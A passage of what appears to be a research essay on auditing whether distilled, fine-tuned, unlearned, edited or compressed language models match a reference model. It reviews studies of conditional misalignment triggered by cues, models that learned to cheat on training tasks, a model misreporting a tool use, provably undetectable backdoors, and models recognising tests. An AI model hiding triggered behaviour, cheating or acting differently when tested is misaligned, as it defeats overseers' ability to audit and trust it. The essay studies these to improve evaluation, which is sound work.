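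These factors have mostly varied together, across different models and measures. An experiment could separate them using three teachers made from the same small language model: one with a broad preference, one with a triggered refusal and one with neither. Their students would start either from that model or from a version with different starting weights. The distillation data would contain no inputs that bring out the behaviour, a few, or many, and students would learn from either the teacher's written text or its full probabilities. Testing all 36 combinations five times each would take 180 training runs, which is feasible with models as small as Pythia's.

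The experimenters should stop training each student when its D on a shared set of ordinary inputs reaches a fixed value that all the students can reach. They could then measure D on inputs that bring out the preference or contain the trigger. Because all the students would match their teachers equally well on ordinary inputs, any difference between conditions would come from the starting weights, the coverage or the training signal. If D on the new inputs were similar across conditions, evaluators could reasonably extrapolate from ordinary inputs. If it varied widely, they would have to directly test each behaviour they care about.

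## Fine-tuned, compressed and unlearned models that pass on some inputs and fail on others

A fine-tuned, edited, unlearned or compressed model starts as an exact copy of its reference model, whereas a distilled student may start from random weights. After the alteration, the copy behaves differently from the reference on some inputs, usually because the developer wanted it to, and the evaluator has to find out which other inputs are affected.

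Developers tend to test a modified model on the inputs they meant to affect and on some standard benchmarks in other subjects. Many known failures appear on inputs outside both groups.

### Questions that mix what to forget with what to keep

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reviewed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested unlearning with one set of questions about the forget set and another about the retain set. In the popular benchmarks, the two sets of questions are largely unrelated. Thaker and colleagues made small changes that combined them, without any adversarial wording.

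One of these benchmarks, WMDP, tests whether a model has lost knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or attack computers. It uses questions from the MMLU exam to check whether the model has kept its general knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 58.1% on MMLU before unlearning and 57.1% after RMU, the unlearning method that WMDP's creators proposed. On those questions, RMU seems to have barely affected the model's general knowledge.

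Thaker and colleagues then replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, almost to the level of guessing, and by nearly 30 points on college biology. A variant of RMU with extra training for robustness did worse than guessing in every category.

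Another benchmark, TOFU, uses invented authors. A model first learns facts about 200 of them and then has to forget some. Thaker and colleagues joined a question about a forgotten author to a question about a retained one. An oracle model answered the first question wrongly and the second correctly, as it should. A model that had learned to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the whole pair. With ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, the classifier let the same pair through and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one about the author it should have forgotten.

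Across many pairs, both methods scored much lower on the retained question than when it appeared alone. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, scored about the same either way, though its score on the question alone was lower than theirs. The usual test would therefore undervalue gradient ascent for anyone whose questions mix subjects.

These methods probably work partly by recognising a subject and spoiling the reply. Thaker and colleagues tested an extreme version, a filter that replaces any reply with a refusal if a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or the answer. On TOFU's largest forget set, it refused 99.7% of the forget questions and every retain question was still answered correctly, although nothing had been unlearned from the underlying model. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on a different shortcut, the word "college" in the sentence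 that the testing software puts before every question to name its subject. That word usually marked a retain question. Without the sentence, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

Changing the input format alone can expose such shortcuts. Thaker and colleagues cite a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books through sentence completions but still answered multiple-choice questions about them. Testing on held-out questions, as in Yang's experiments, partly addresses this problem.

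### Mentioning an edited fact

Model editing changes a few weights to replace a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME and a test called CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false statements to insert. If an edit makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, the evaluator asks about other things in Paris, which the model should still place there. The side-effect score is the share of these prompts on which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one.

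Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited fact in front of each neighbouring prompt. One prompt reads, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The first sentence is the edit, and the right completion is still "French". They called the resulting benchmark CounterFact+ and used it to test three editing methods on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. ROME changes one layer, MEMIT spreads the edit over several, and FT-L fine-tunes one layer while limiting how far each weight can move.

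| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

On the standard test, MEMIT scores almost as well as the unedited model, but on CounterFact+ it scores well below FT-L. The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared. Only the drop beyond the unedited model's is therefore due to the edit, and it is 0.26 for ROME, 0.22 for MEMIT and 0.05 for FT-L. FT-L also does less well on rephrasings of the edited fact, so it may cause fewer side effects partly because it changes less.

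Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the unedited model. It rose about elevenfold from the first test to the second for MEMIT, fivefold for ROME and 1.6-fold for FT-L. Only these ratios are useful, because the published KL values seem too small. On CounterFact+, ROME's edits changed the average difference in probability between the correct and inserted answers by 0.23, which requires a KL of at least 0.026 nats, but the published figure is 0.000018. The software probably averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, as the formula requires.

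The added sentence reflects how people mention one subject and then move on to another. After ROME edited a smaller model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" led the model to complete the sentence with "Rome".

### Cues left over from fine-tuning

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

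Developers have since found that they can bring the first figure close to zero by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on harmless examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these remedies also work when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They asked every fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", sampled 100 answers to each, and had other models judge the answers.

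| Fine-tuning | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% | Instruction to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% | Same |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | 0.1% or less | 0.41% | Same |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions | A mention of seafood, fishing or shipping |
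| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% | A note that the answer is for a class |

None of the cues contains a harmful request. The fish-recipe model's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time for someone bored on a fishing trip, but never for someone bored on a road trip. The cues alone don't explain the results. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the coding instruction, and models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost none when told that the answer was for a class.

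Mixing in a little harmless data made the standard questions useless as a test. In the second row, ordinary chats made up only a tenth of the data, yet the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions was under 0.4%. The remedy in the third row worked much better and removed most of the problem. Its 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 across three training runs. The result for teaching requests also depended on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the same data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the cue.

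On some of the eight questions, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding instruction peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined as the share rose further, a pattern that averaging over the questions obscures. An evaluator who tested only one of those questions could conclude that more insecure code makes a model safer.

A later experiment by Betley and colleagues produced a model with a clearer trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with harmless-looking answers that match Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format, in which case it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

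Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the odd behaviour seem reasonable. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of ten runs, even when the prompt asked for the unusual format. But when the prompt also included the inoculation instruction, the model named itself Hitler nearly every time. In some runs, the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which an evaluator would be unlikely to try, had a similar effect.

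The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B. Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 25–29% of the time with LoRA and 21–22% with full fine-tuning, though most of these figures come from single runs. Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only with LoRA, and the rate with full fine-tuning stayed near zero. Given the results with cues, that near-zero rate on general questions is weak evidence of how the fully fine-tuned model would answer in a coding format.

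All these datasets are artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, and the models learned to cheat on their tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

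### Models trained to reason

Developers train chat models to write out their reasoning in order to improve their answers to hard problems, and mostly test the resulting models on hard problems. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares open reasoning models with chat models of similar size and family. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning models scored 70.8% and the chat models 49.8%. The paper also tests the models on inputs unrelated to mathematics. The figures below are averages over several models, and lower is better.

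| Inputs | Chat models | Fine-tuned on written reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Stereotypes, instructions that invite bias in general | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |

The models fine-tuned on written reasoning agree with stereotypes about as often as the chat models do when the instructions are neutral, but almost four times as often when the instructions invite bias. The distilled models look nearly unchanged on toxicity, but they agree with stereotypes at least twice as often. They also became better at protecting personal data. After three examples in which the assistant disclosed such data, the chat models disclosed more in 96.5% of cases and the distilled models in 49.7%. So the inputs that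 reveal a change depend on how the developer trained the model.

The comparison may overstate how much caution the distilled models lost, because DeepSeek made them from base versions of Qwen and Llama that had not had chat training and may never have had some of that caution. Some of the scoring is also odd. On short ethical questions, the models fine-tuned on written reasoning refused 82.7% of the time and were right 25.7% of the time, which adds up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both.

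### Compression and the text used to check it

Compression, unlike fine-tuning and unlearning, is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. But it can affect some behaviours more than others. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models kept their exam scores but did worse in conversation. The effects probably also vary with the language and length of the text.

Many compression methods decide how to round a model's weights by checking the results on a sample of text. Suppose one unit adds two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.4, and the compressed version can use only whole-number weights. The original unit gives 0.8 on English text, which activates both inputs, and 0.4 on Thai text, which activates only the first.

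| Rounded weights | Error on English | Error on Thai |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (nearest whole numbers) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A method that checks its results on English text will choose one of the last two rows, but the English text provides no basis for choosing between them. If the method picks the second row, the model will do better on English and worse on Thai than it would with simple rounding. An evaluator who also tests on English will see only the improvement.

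Long documents can magnify an error that is harmless in a short prompt. To answer a question about a document, a model has to give enough attention to the relevant word. Attention is shared out by the softmax function. If the relevant word's score leads every other word's by s, and there are n other words, its share is

e^s / (e^s + n)

Suppose compression reduces a word's logit lead over each of the other words from 12 to 10. With 1,000 other words, its probability falls from 99.4% to 95.7%, which may not affect the answer. With 100,000 other words, it falls from 62% to 18%.

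These calculations show how a compressed model could pass on short English prompts and fail on other inputs, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the compression method. A developer with users in many languages should test each major language separately, with prompts of the lengths those users send.

### When the new task predicts changes elsewhere

Some evidence suggests that testing a model on a limited set of inputs can reveal changes in its behavior on others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between a model and its fine-tuned copy, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the copy has forgotten about other tasks.

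They trained a small network on pictures of digits and of clothes. Then they fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even digit. Networks can do this task equally accurately while differing greatly in how closely they match the original network's behaviour. A curve based on KL(original‖fine-tuned) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. KL in the other direction explained 93% and total variation 80%. Measures of how far the weights or the internal representations had moved explained 34% to 58%.

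To test whether KL was more than a symptom of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would minimize KL and trained a network on them. It forgot less than any other network with the same accuracy. They also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment.

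Reinforcement learning did much less damage than fine-tuning on written examples. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy data. The model learns from answers it already gives fairly often, so training needs to change it less.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less, but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. The correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. When one small Llama model was fine-tuned in two ways on the same task, average accuracy on other tasks fell by 6.9 points at a KL of 52.4 and by 26.2 points at a KL of 61.1. In a small Qwen model, the version with a KL of 3.0 forgot slightly more than the version with a KL of 9.2. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may account for some of the scatter.

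Fine-tuning can severely damage a model's other abilities even when it learns the new task well. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, a number puzzle. Before training, a judge preferred its chat replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. That rate was 0.0% after fine-tuning on written solutions and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

Kini and colleagues suggest that KL also explains the decline in their reasoning models, and they measured it on small ones. On toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, KL from the chat model was 346 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 357 for the distilled one. Average toxicity rose by 13.7 points with reinforcement learning but only 2.6 with distillation. The comparison is rough because the toxicity averages include larger models, but it suggests that KL can be high without much harm, perhaps because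 long replies accumulate KL from differences in style.

KL on the new task seems to be a useful warning that takes little compute. If it is high, the developer should expect losses on other tasks, though it won't show which abilities have suffered. If it is low, average scores on other benchmarks have probably held up. KL is much weaker evidence about a particular behaviour. One of the six benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used to measure forgetting is TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes scored as well on it as the original GPT-4o, so even a perfect prediction of that score would not have revealed what the model says about fishing trips.

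### Which inputs should be allowed to change

For most alterations, a low D between the altered model and the original is the wrong goal. An edit that does nothing has a D of zero. The evaluator therefore has to split the reference distribution into inputs on which behaviour should stay the same and inputs on which it should change, and give each part its own standard:

D_keep = E_{x∼π_keep} [ d( P_original(·|x), Q(·|x) ) ]

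D_change = E_{x∼π_change} [ d( P_target(·|x), Q(·|x) ) ]

P_target is a model that behaves as the altered model should. In unlearning, it is the oracle model. A developer who can train an oracle hardly needs to separate forget questions from retain questions, because the oracle's replies set the standard for every input, including the paired questions about authors. The separation is mostly a substitute for the oracle when none is available.

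When a single fact is edited, there is usually no target model to compare against, so evaluators check particular answers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tests whether the model gives the new fact, whether it still does when the question is rephrased, and whether neighbouring facts stay the same. It combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lowest. Scores of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.33 have an ordinary average of 0.74 and a harmonic mean of 0.58. Setting a minimum for each score would be clearer still, because a user who depends on the neighbouring facts gains nothing from high scores on the other two tests.

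For some inputs, it is hard to tell whether a change in behavior is intended or is damage. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on college virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance level. This looks like damage, because WMDP lists virology among the knowledge to keep. But a model that had never read about dangerous viruses might also do badly in virology, and Thaker and colleagues point out that successful unlearning should lower scores on retain questions that depend on the forgotten material. Model edits raise the same difficulty. If a model is edited to place the Louvre in Rome, its answer to "Where can I see the Mona Lisa?" should probably change too. The evaluator should decide such cases before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to classify every failure as an intended change.

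A split should be tested, for example by having people who didn't design the alteration sort a random sample of real prompts. If they often disagree, the expectations are too vague to test. The share of prompts they can't place also matters, because even 3% could push the average total variation well past a tolerance of 0.01.

Another way to check a set of inputs is to test models whose status is already known. An oracle, or a second retraining with different random weights, should pass. The unaltered model should fail on the inputs that ought to change, and an obvious cheat should fail somewhere. TOFU's questions don't catch the name filter, which scores nearly perfectly on them. Adding the paired questions would help, since the filter would refuse both in each pair.

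The verdict should also hold when the two parts are combined in ordinary ways, such as when a question about one subject follows a mention of the other. CounterFact's verdicts on ROME and MEMIT do not hold for such combinations. If new prompts from another writer give a clearly different result, the original prompts were too narrow.

Finally, the inputs on which the model's behavior should stay the same ought to include some that resemble the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code should ask it ordinary questions in a coding format, and one who used inoculation prompting should try the inoculation instruction, variations on it and its opposite. The developer can do this fairly easily, but an outside auditor who has never seen the training data is unlikely to guess the right cues, as Dubiński and colleagues warn. The auditor should at least ask the developer which subjects,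 formats and instructions the data contained.

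## Whether a test of practical size can rule out rare or concealed differences

An auditor who can't guess which cues make two models behave differently may test both on a large random sample and hope it includes one. If the test finds no difference, how strongly that counts against one existing depends on how rare the difference would be and whether someone has hidden it.

### What a clean sample shows

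Suppose an auditor draws n prompts independently from π, and the two models agree on all of them. If the models really disagree on a share p of prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n prompts shows no differences, the 95% upper bound on the rate of differences is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 prompts, the bound is 0.03%. If people send the model ten million queries a day, that still allows 3,000 differing answers a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 30 million prompts with no differences. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of n inputs can't distinguish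 between rates far below 1/n, because the number of rare outputs found is almost always zero.

The rule applies only if the auditor sees no disagreements at all, but often the reference model also misbehaves occasionally. Suppose it gives a harmful reply to 10 of every 100,000 prompts, and the candidate does so for 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% error level, the auditor needs about

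(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0001 + 0.00015) / 0.00005² ≈ 620,000 prompts for each model.

Large developers can run tests of roughly this size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next reply. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the replayed conversations with the rate after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. It also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 50 times a day.

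Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Across the 20 behaviours they tracked for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half.

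Collecting only one reply to each prompt can also hide a difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When each model gave only its most probable reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, and Phi-4 answered 1.0%. When they sampled 10,000 replies to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests, Qwen to 63.9% and Phi-4 to 27.1%. An auditor who saw only the most probable replies would have judged the three models about equally safe.

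### Oversampling risky prompts

An auditor who suspects where the differences lie can test more prompts of that kind. Suppose 0.1% of real prompts concern dangerous subjects, and the models disagree on 2% of those and agree on everything else. They then disagree on 0.002% of all prompts, which is 200 answers a day at 10 million prompts a day. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain only about ten on dangerous subjects and would have about an 82% chance of showing no disagreement.

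If the auditor makes half the sample risky, about 100 of the 5,000 risky prompts will reveal a disagreement. The auditor can still recover the rate in actual use by giving each prompt a weight, which is its probability under π divided by its probability under the test distribution q:

D = E_{x∼q} [ (π(x) / q(x)) · d(x) ]

This is importance sampling, where d(x) is 1 when the models disagree and 0 otherwise. Each risky prompt has a weight of 0.1% / 50% = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.002%, which is correct.

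Oversampling risky prompts helps less when the auditor finds no differences. A clean result on 5,000 risky prompts limits the disagreement on such prompts to 0.06%, or about six answers a day. But the auditor has tested only 5,000 ordinary prompts, and a clean result on those still allows about 6,000 differing answers a day. This guarantee is half as strong as the plain sample's, unless there is good reason to think ordinary prompts are safe. The model that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes gave harmful advice to people who mentioned a fishing trip, and few auditors would have classed those prompts as risky.

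Importance sampling also becomes erratic when q makes some prompts much rarer than they are in actual use. A single disagreement on such a prompt gets a very large weight, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes it.

### Estimating behaviour that is too rare to count

Researchers have tried to estimate the frequency of rare behaviours without waiting for them to appear at their natural rate. Most of their studies examine one model at a time, but an auditor could apply the methods to both models and compare the results, or use them to estimate how often the two models disagree.

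Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that a random reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁵, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. They assume that it shrinks by a sixth of its current value with every tenfold increase in prompts. The top 0.001% should then have a probability of at least 10⁻³·⁵, or about one in 3,000.

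Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among 90,000 prompts, that a model would reveal how to make dangerous substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A developer can use such rough forecasts as a warning of trouble, but not to show that two models misbehave equally often. The forecasts also rely on the assumption that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

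Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to replies instead of prompts. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The method requires access to the model's weights. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, so 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

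Rewording a request can also change the method's estimate greatly. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was five in a trillion. It rose to 1.5 in 1,000 when another AI model reworded the request without trying to trick Phi-4. The lower figure is doubtful, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against samples of 10,000 replies, which can't confirm a probability that small. But the size of the change suggests that an auditor should compare the models on several wordings of each request.

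Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events in tiny language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output, for tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the token and used importance sampling to correct for the search. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity were less accurate, but they can work without finding such an input.

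Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the known true rates to adjust the estimates before scoring them, which an auditor couldn't do. The better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods tended to overestimate the rates. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. An auditor mainly worried about missing a harmful difference may prefer a method that overestimates.

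*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces extreme behaviour, using only prompts and replies. The method generates prompts automatically, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, varies them slightly and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that only one prompt in 1,000 would produce. The paper estimates how often models produce extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, so the estimates depend on that rule and don't show how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

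This search works because reply length varies gradually, so an auditor can start from a prompt that produces a long reply and look nearby for one that produces a longer reply. But if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, an auditor who gets one character wrong sees no sign of being close. Extrapolation has the same weakness, since prompts without the password may show no trace of the behaviour.

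### Differences that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a difference between two classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) from every practical search. For every training procedure, the trainer can produce a backdoored classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

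The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

An auditor who can efficiently draw prompts from π can also efficiently search for a difference, by comparing the models on each prompt drawn. If the models differed on more than a negligible share of π, this search would eventually succeed, which the theorem rules out. So D, measured with total variation, must be negligible for every distribution that the auditor can sample efficiently without the key. These distributions include customers' prompts, benchmarks and prompts from an AI agent that searches for differences. The worst-case difference M is still as large as possible,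 because a person with the key can reverse the model's answer.

The models behave the same for every user without the key, as people who judge sameness by actual use could point out, but the auditor cannot sample the inputs of a user who has it.

Access to the weights doesn't make a triggering input easier to find, although it may reveal that someone has added a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple kinds of network, even a full inspection of the weights and training data wouldn't reveal a backdoor. These proofs rest on different cryptographic assumptions.

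Retraining isn't a reliable remedy either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. An auditor retraining such a network might become suspicious when it didn't change, but wouldn't learn what the trigger was.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Using a backdoor means sending the trigger, which gives the defender another chance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this situation as a game:

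1. The attacker chooses π and an original model that answers yes or no to every input.
2. Chance selects a trigger from π.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer from the original on the trigger, and disagrees with it on at most a share ε of inputs from π.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which. Each is equally likely.

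The defender can inspect the model and see its answers to random inputs from π, but has no copy of the original to compare it with.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose everything, including the trigger, would win easily. For example, the original model could output yes only on the trigger, and the backdoored model could output yes only on one other input, picked at random. In both cases the defender would see a model that outputs yes on a single input, and a different input that looks ordinary.

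How well a defender with unlimited computing time can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of models that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for models that call a number "high" if it exceeds some cutoff and "low" otherwise, because a cutoff can make any single number high or low, but no cutoff makes 3 high and 5 low.

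Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender uses random examples of the model's answers to predict its answer to the incoming input, and repeats this with fresh examples. If the majority prediction differs from the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof shows that the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

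Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way. If the backdoored model almost always agrees with the original, the random examples will almost certainly show the original's behaviour, and the defender can learn from them what the answer should have been. But large neural networks can memorise a huge number of arbitrary answers, which gives them a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs.

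The general method also takes too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But they prove that none exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes essentially every program of practical size. For that class, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

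The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't apply to checking inputs as they arrive, because it concerns searching for a trigger among all possible inputs. In the game, the attacker supplies the trigger, and the defender has to judge only that input. Such checks could help a hospital block a suspicious reply, but they don't let an auditor certify in advance that two models behave the same.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest defending the model while it runs by adding random noise to each input and averaging its answers. This cancels triggers that depend on tiny changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes.

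A user who still has the reference model can run both models on incoming prompts and compare the answers. Checking every prompt would cancel the savings from switching to a cheaper model. If the user checks a random 1% of prompts, the chance of catching the trigger at least once is about 63% when the attacker sends it 100 times, but only 1% when the attacker needs to send it just once.

### Tests that a seller or a model can recognise

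A dishonest seller could hide a difference without cryptography by singling out test prompts and treating them differently. The rank-based uniformity test uses ordinary chat prompts to prevent this. A model itself might also detect a test and behave differently.

Suppose a candidate model matches the reference model whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and differs by an average of Δ otherwise. If it takes a share t of test prompts and a share r of real prompts for tests, then

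D on the test = (1 − t) · Δ

D in actual use = (1 − r) · Δ

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but almost 100% of traditional tests, most of which used artificial examples. If a model's behaviour depended on these labels, a traditional test would miss almost all of the difference, while replayed conversations would show nearly the same D as actual use.

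OpenAI measured its own model here, and the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted. But OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested or supervised, and again found similar rates in real and replayed conversations.

Agents are harder to test realistically because they use tools, and the tools' responses can reveal that a run is a test. OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools. At first, a program that tried to tell simulated runs from real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model access to the original run, the code the agent was working on, and records of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

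Keeping test prompts secret stops developers from training on them, but doesn't stop a model from recognising their style. Natural-looking prompts are better, and a random sample of real prompts is safest. If the prompt is the only clue, t − r can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of test and real prompts. If the distributions are identical, no detector can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Sellers also have other clues, including the auditor's account, payment details and pattern of requests, so the audit should come from ordinary accounts at ordinary times.

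Prompts that are good at exposing rare differences are often easy to recognise. In the oversampling example, risky prompts made up half the test but only 0.1% of real traffic, so a seller could identify such an audit after a few prompts. The auditor could spread the risky prompts over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, but this costs more and takes longer.

Outside auditors also have less access to real prompts than developers do. When OpenAI used public conversations from WildChat instead of its own recent traffic, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to help an outsider find large changes in common behaviours.

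### How likely each case is, and what could settle the matter

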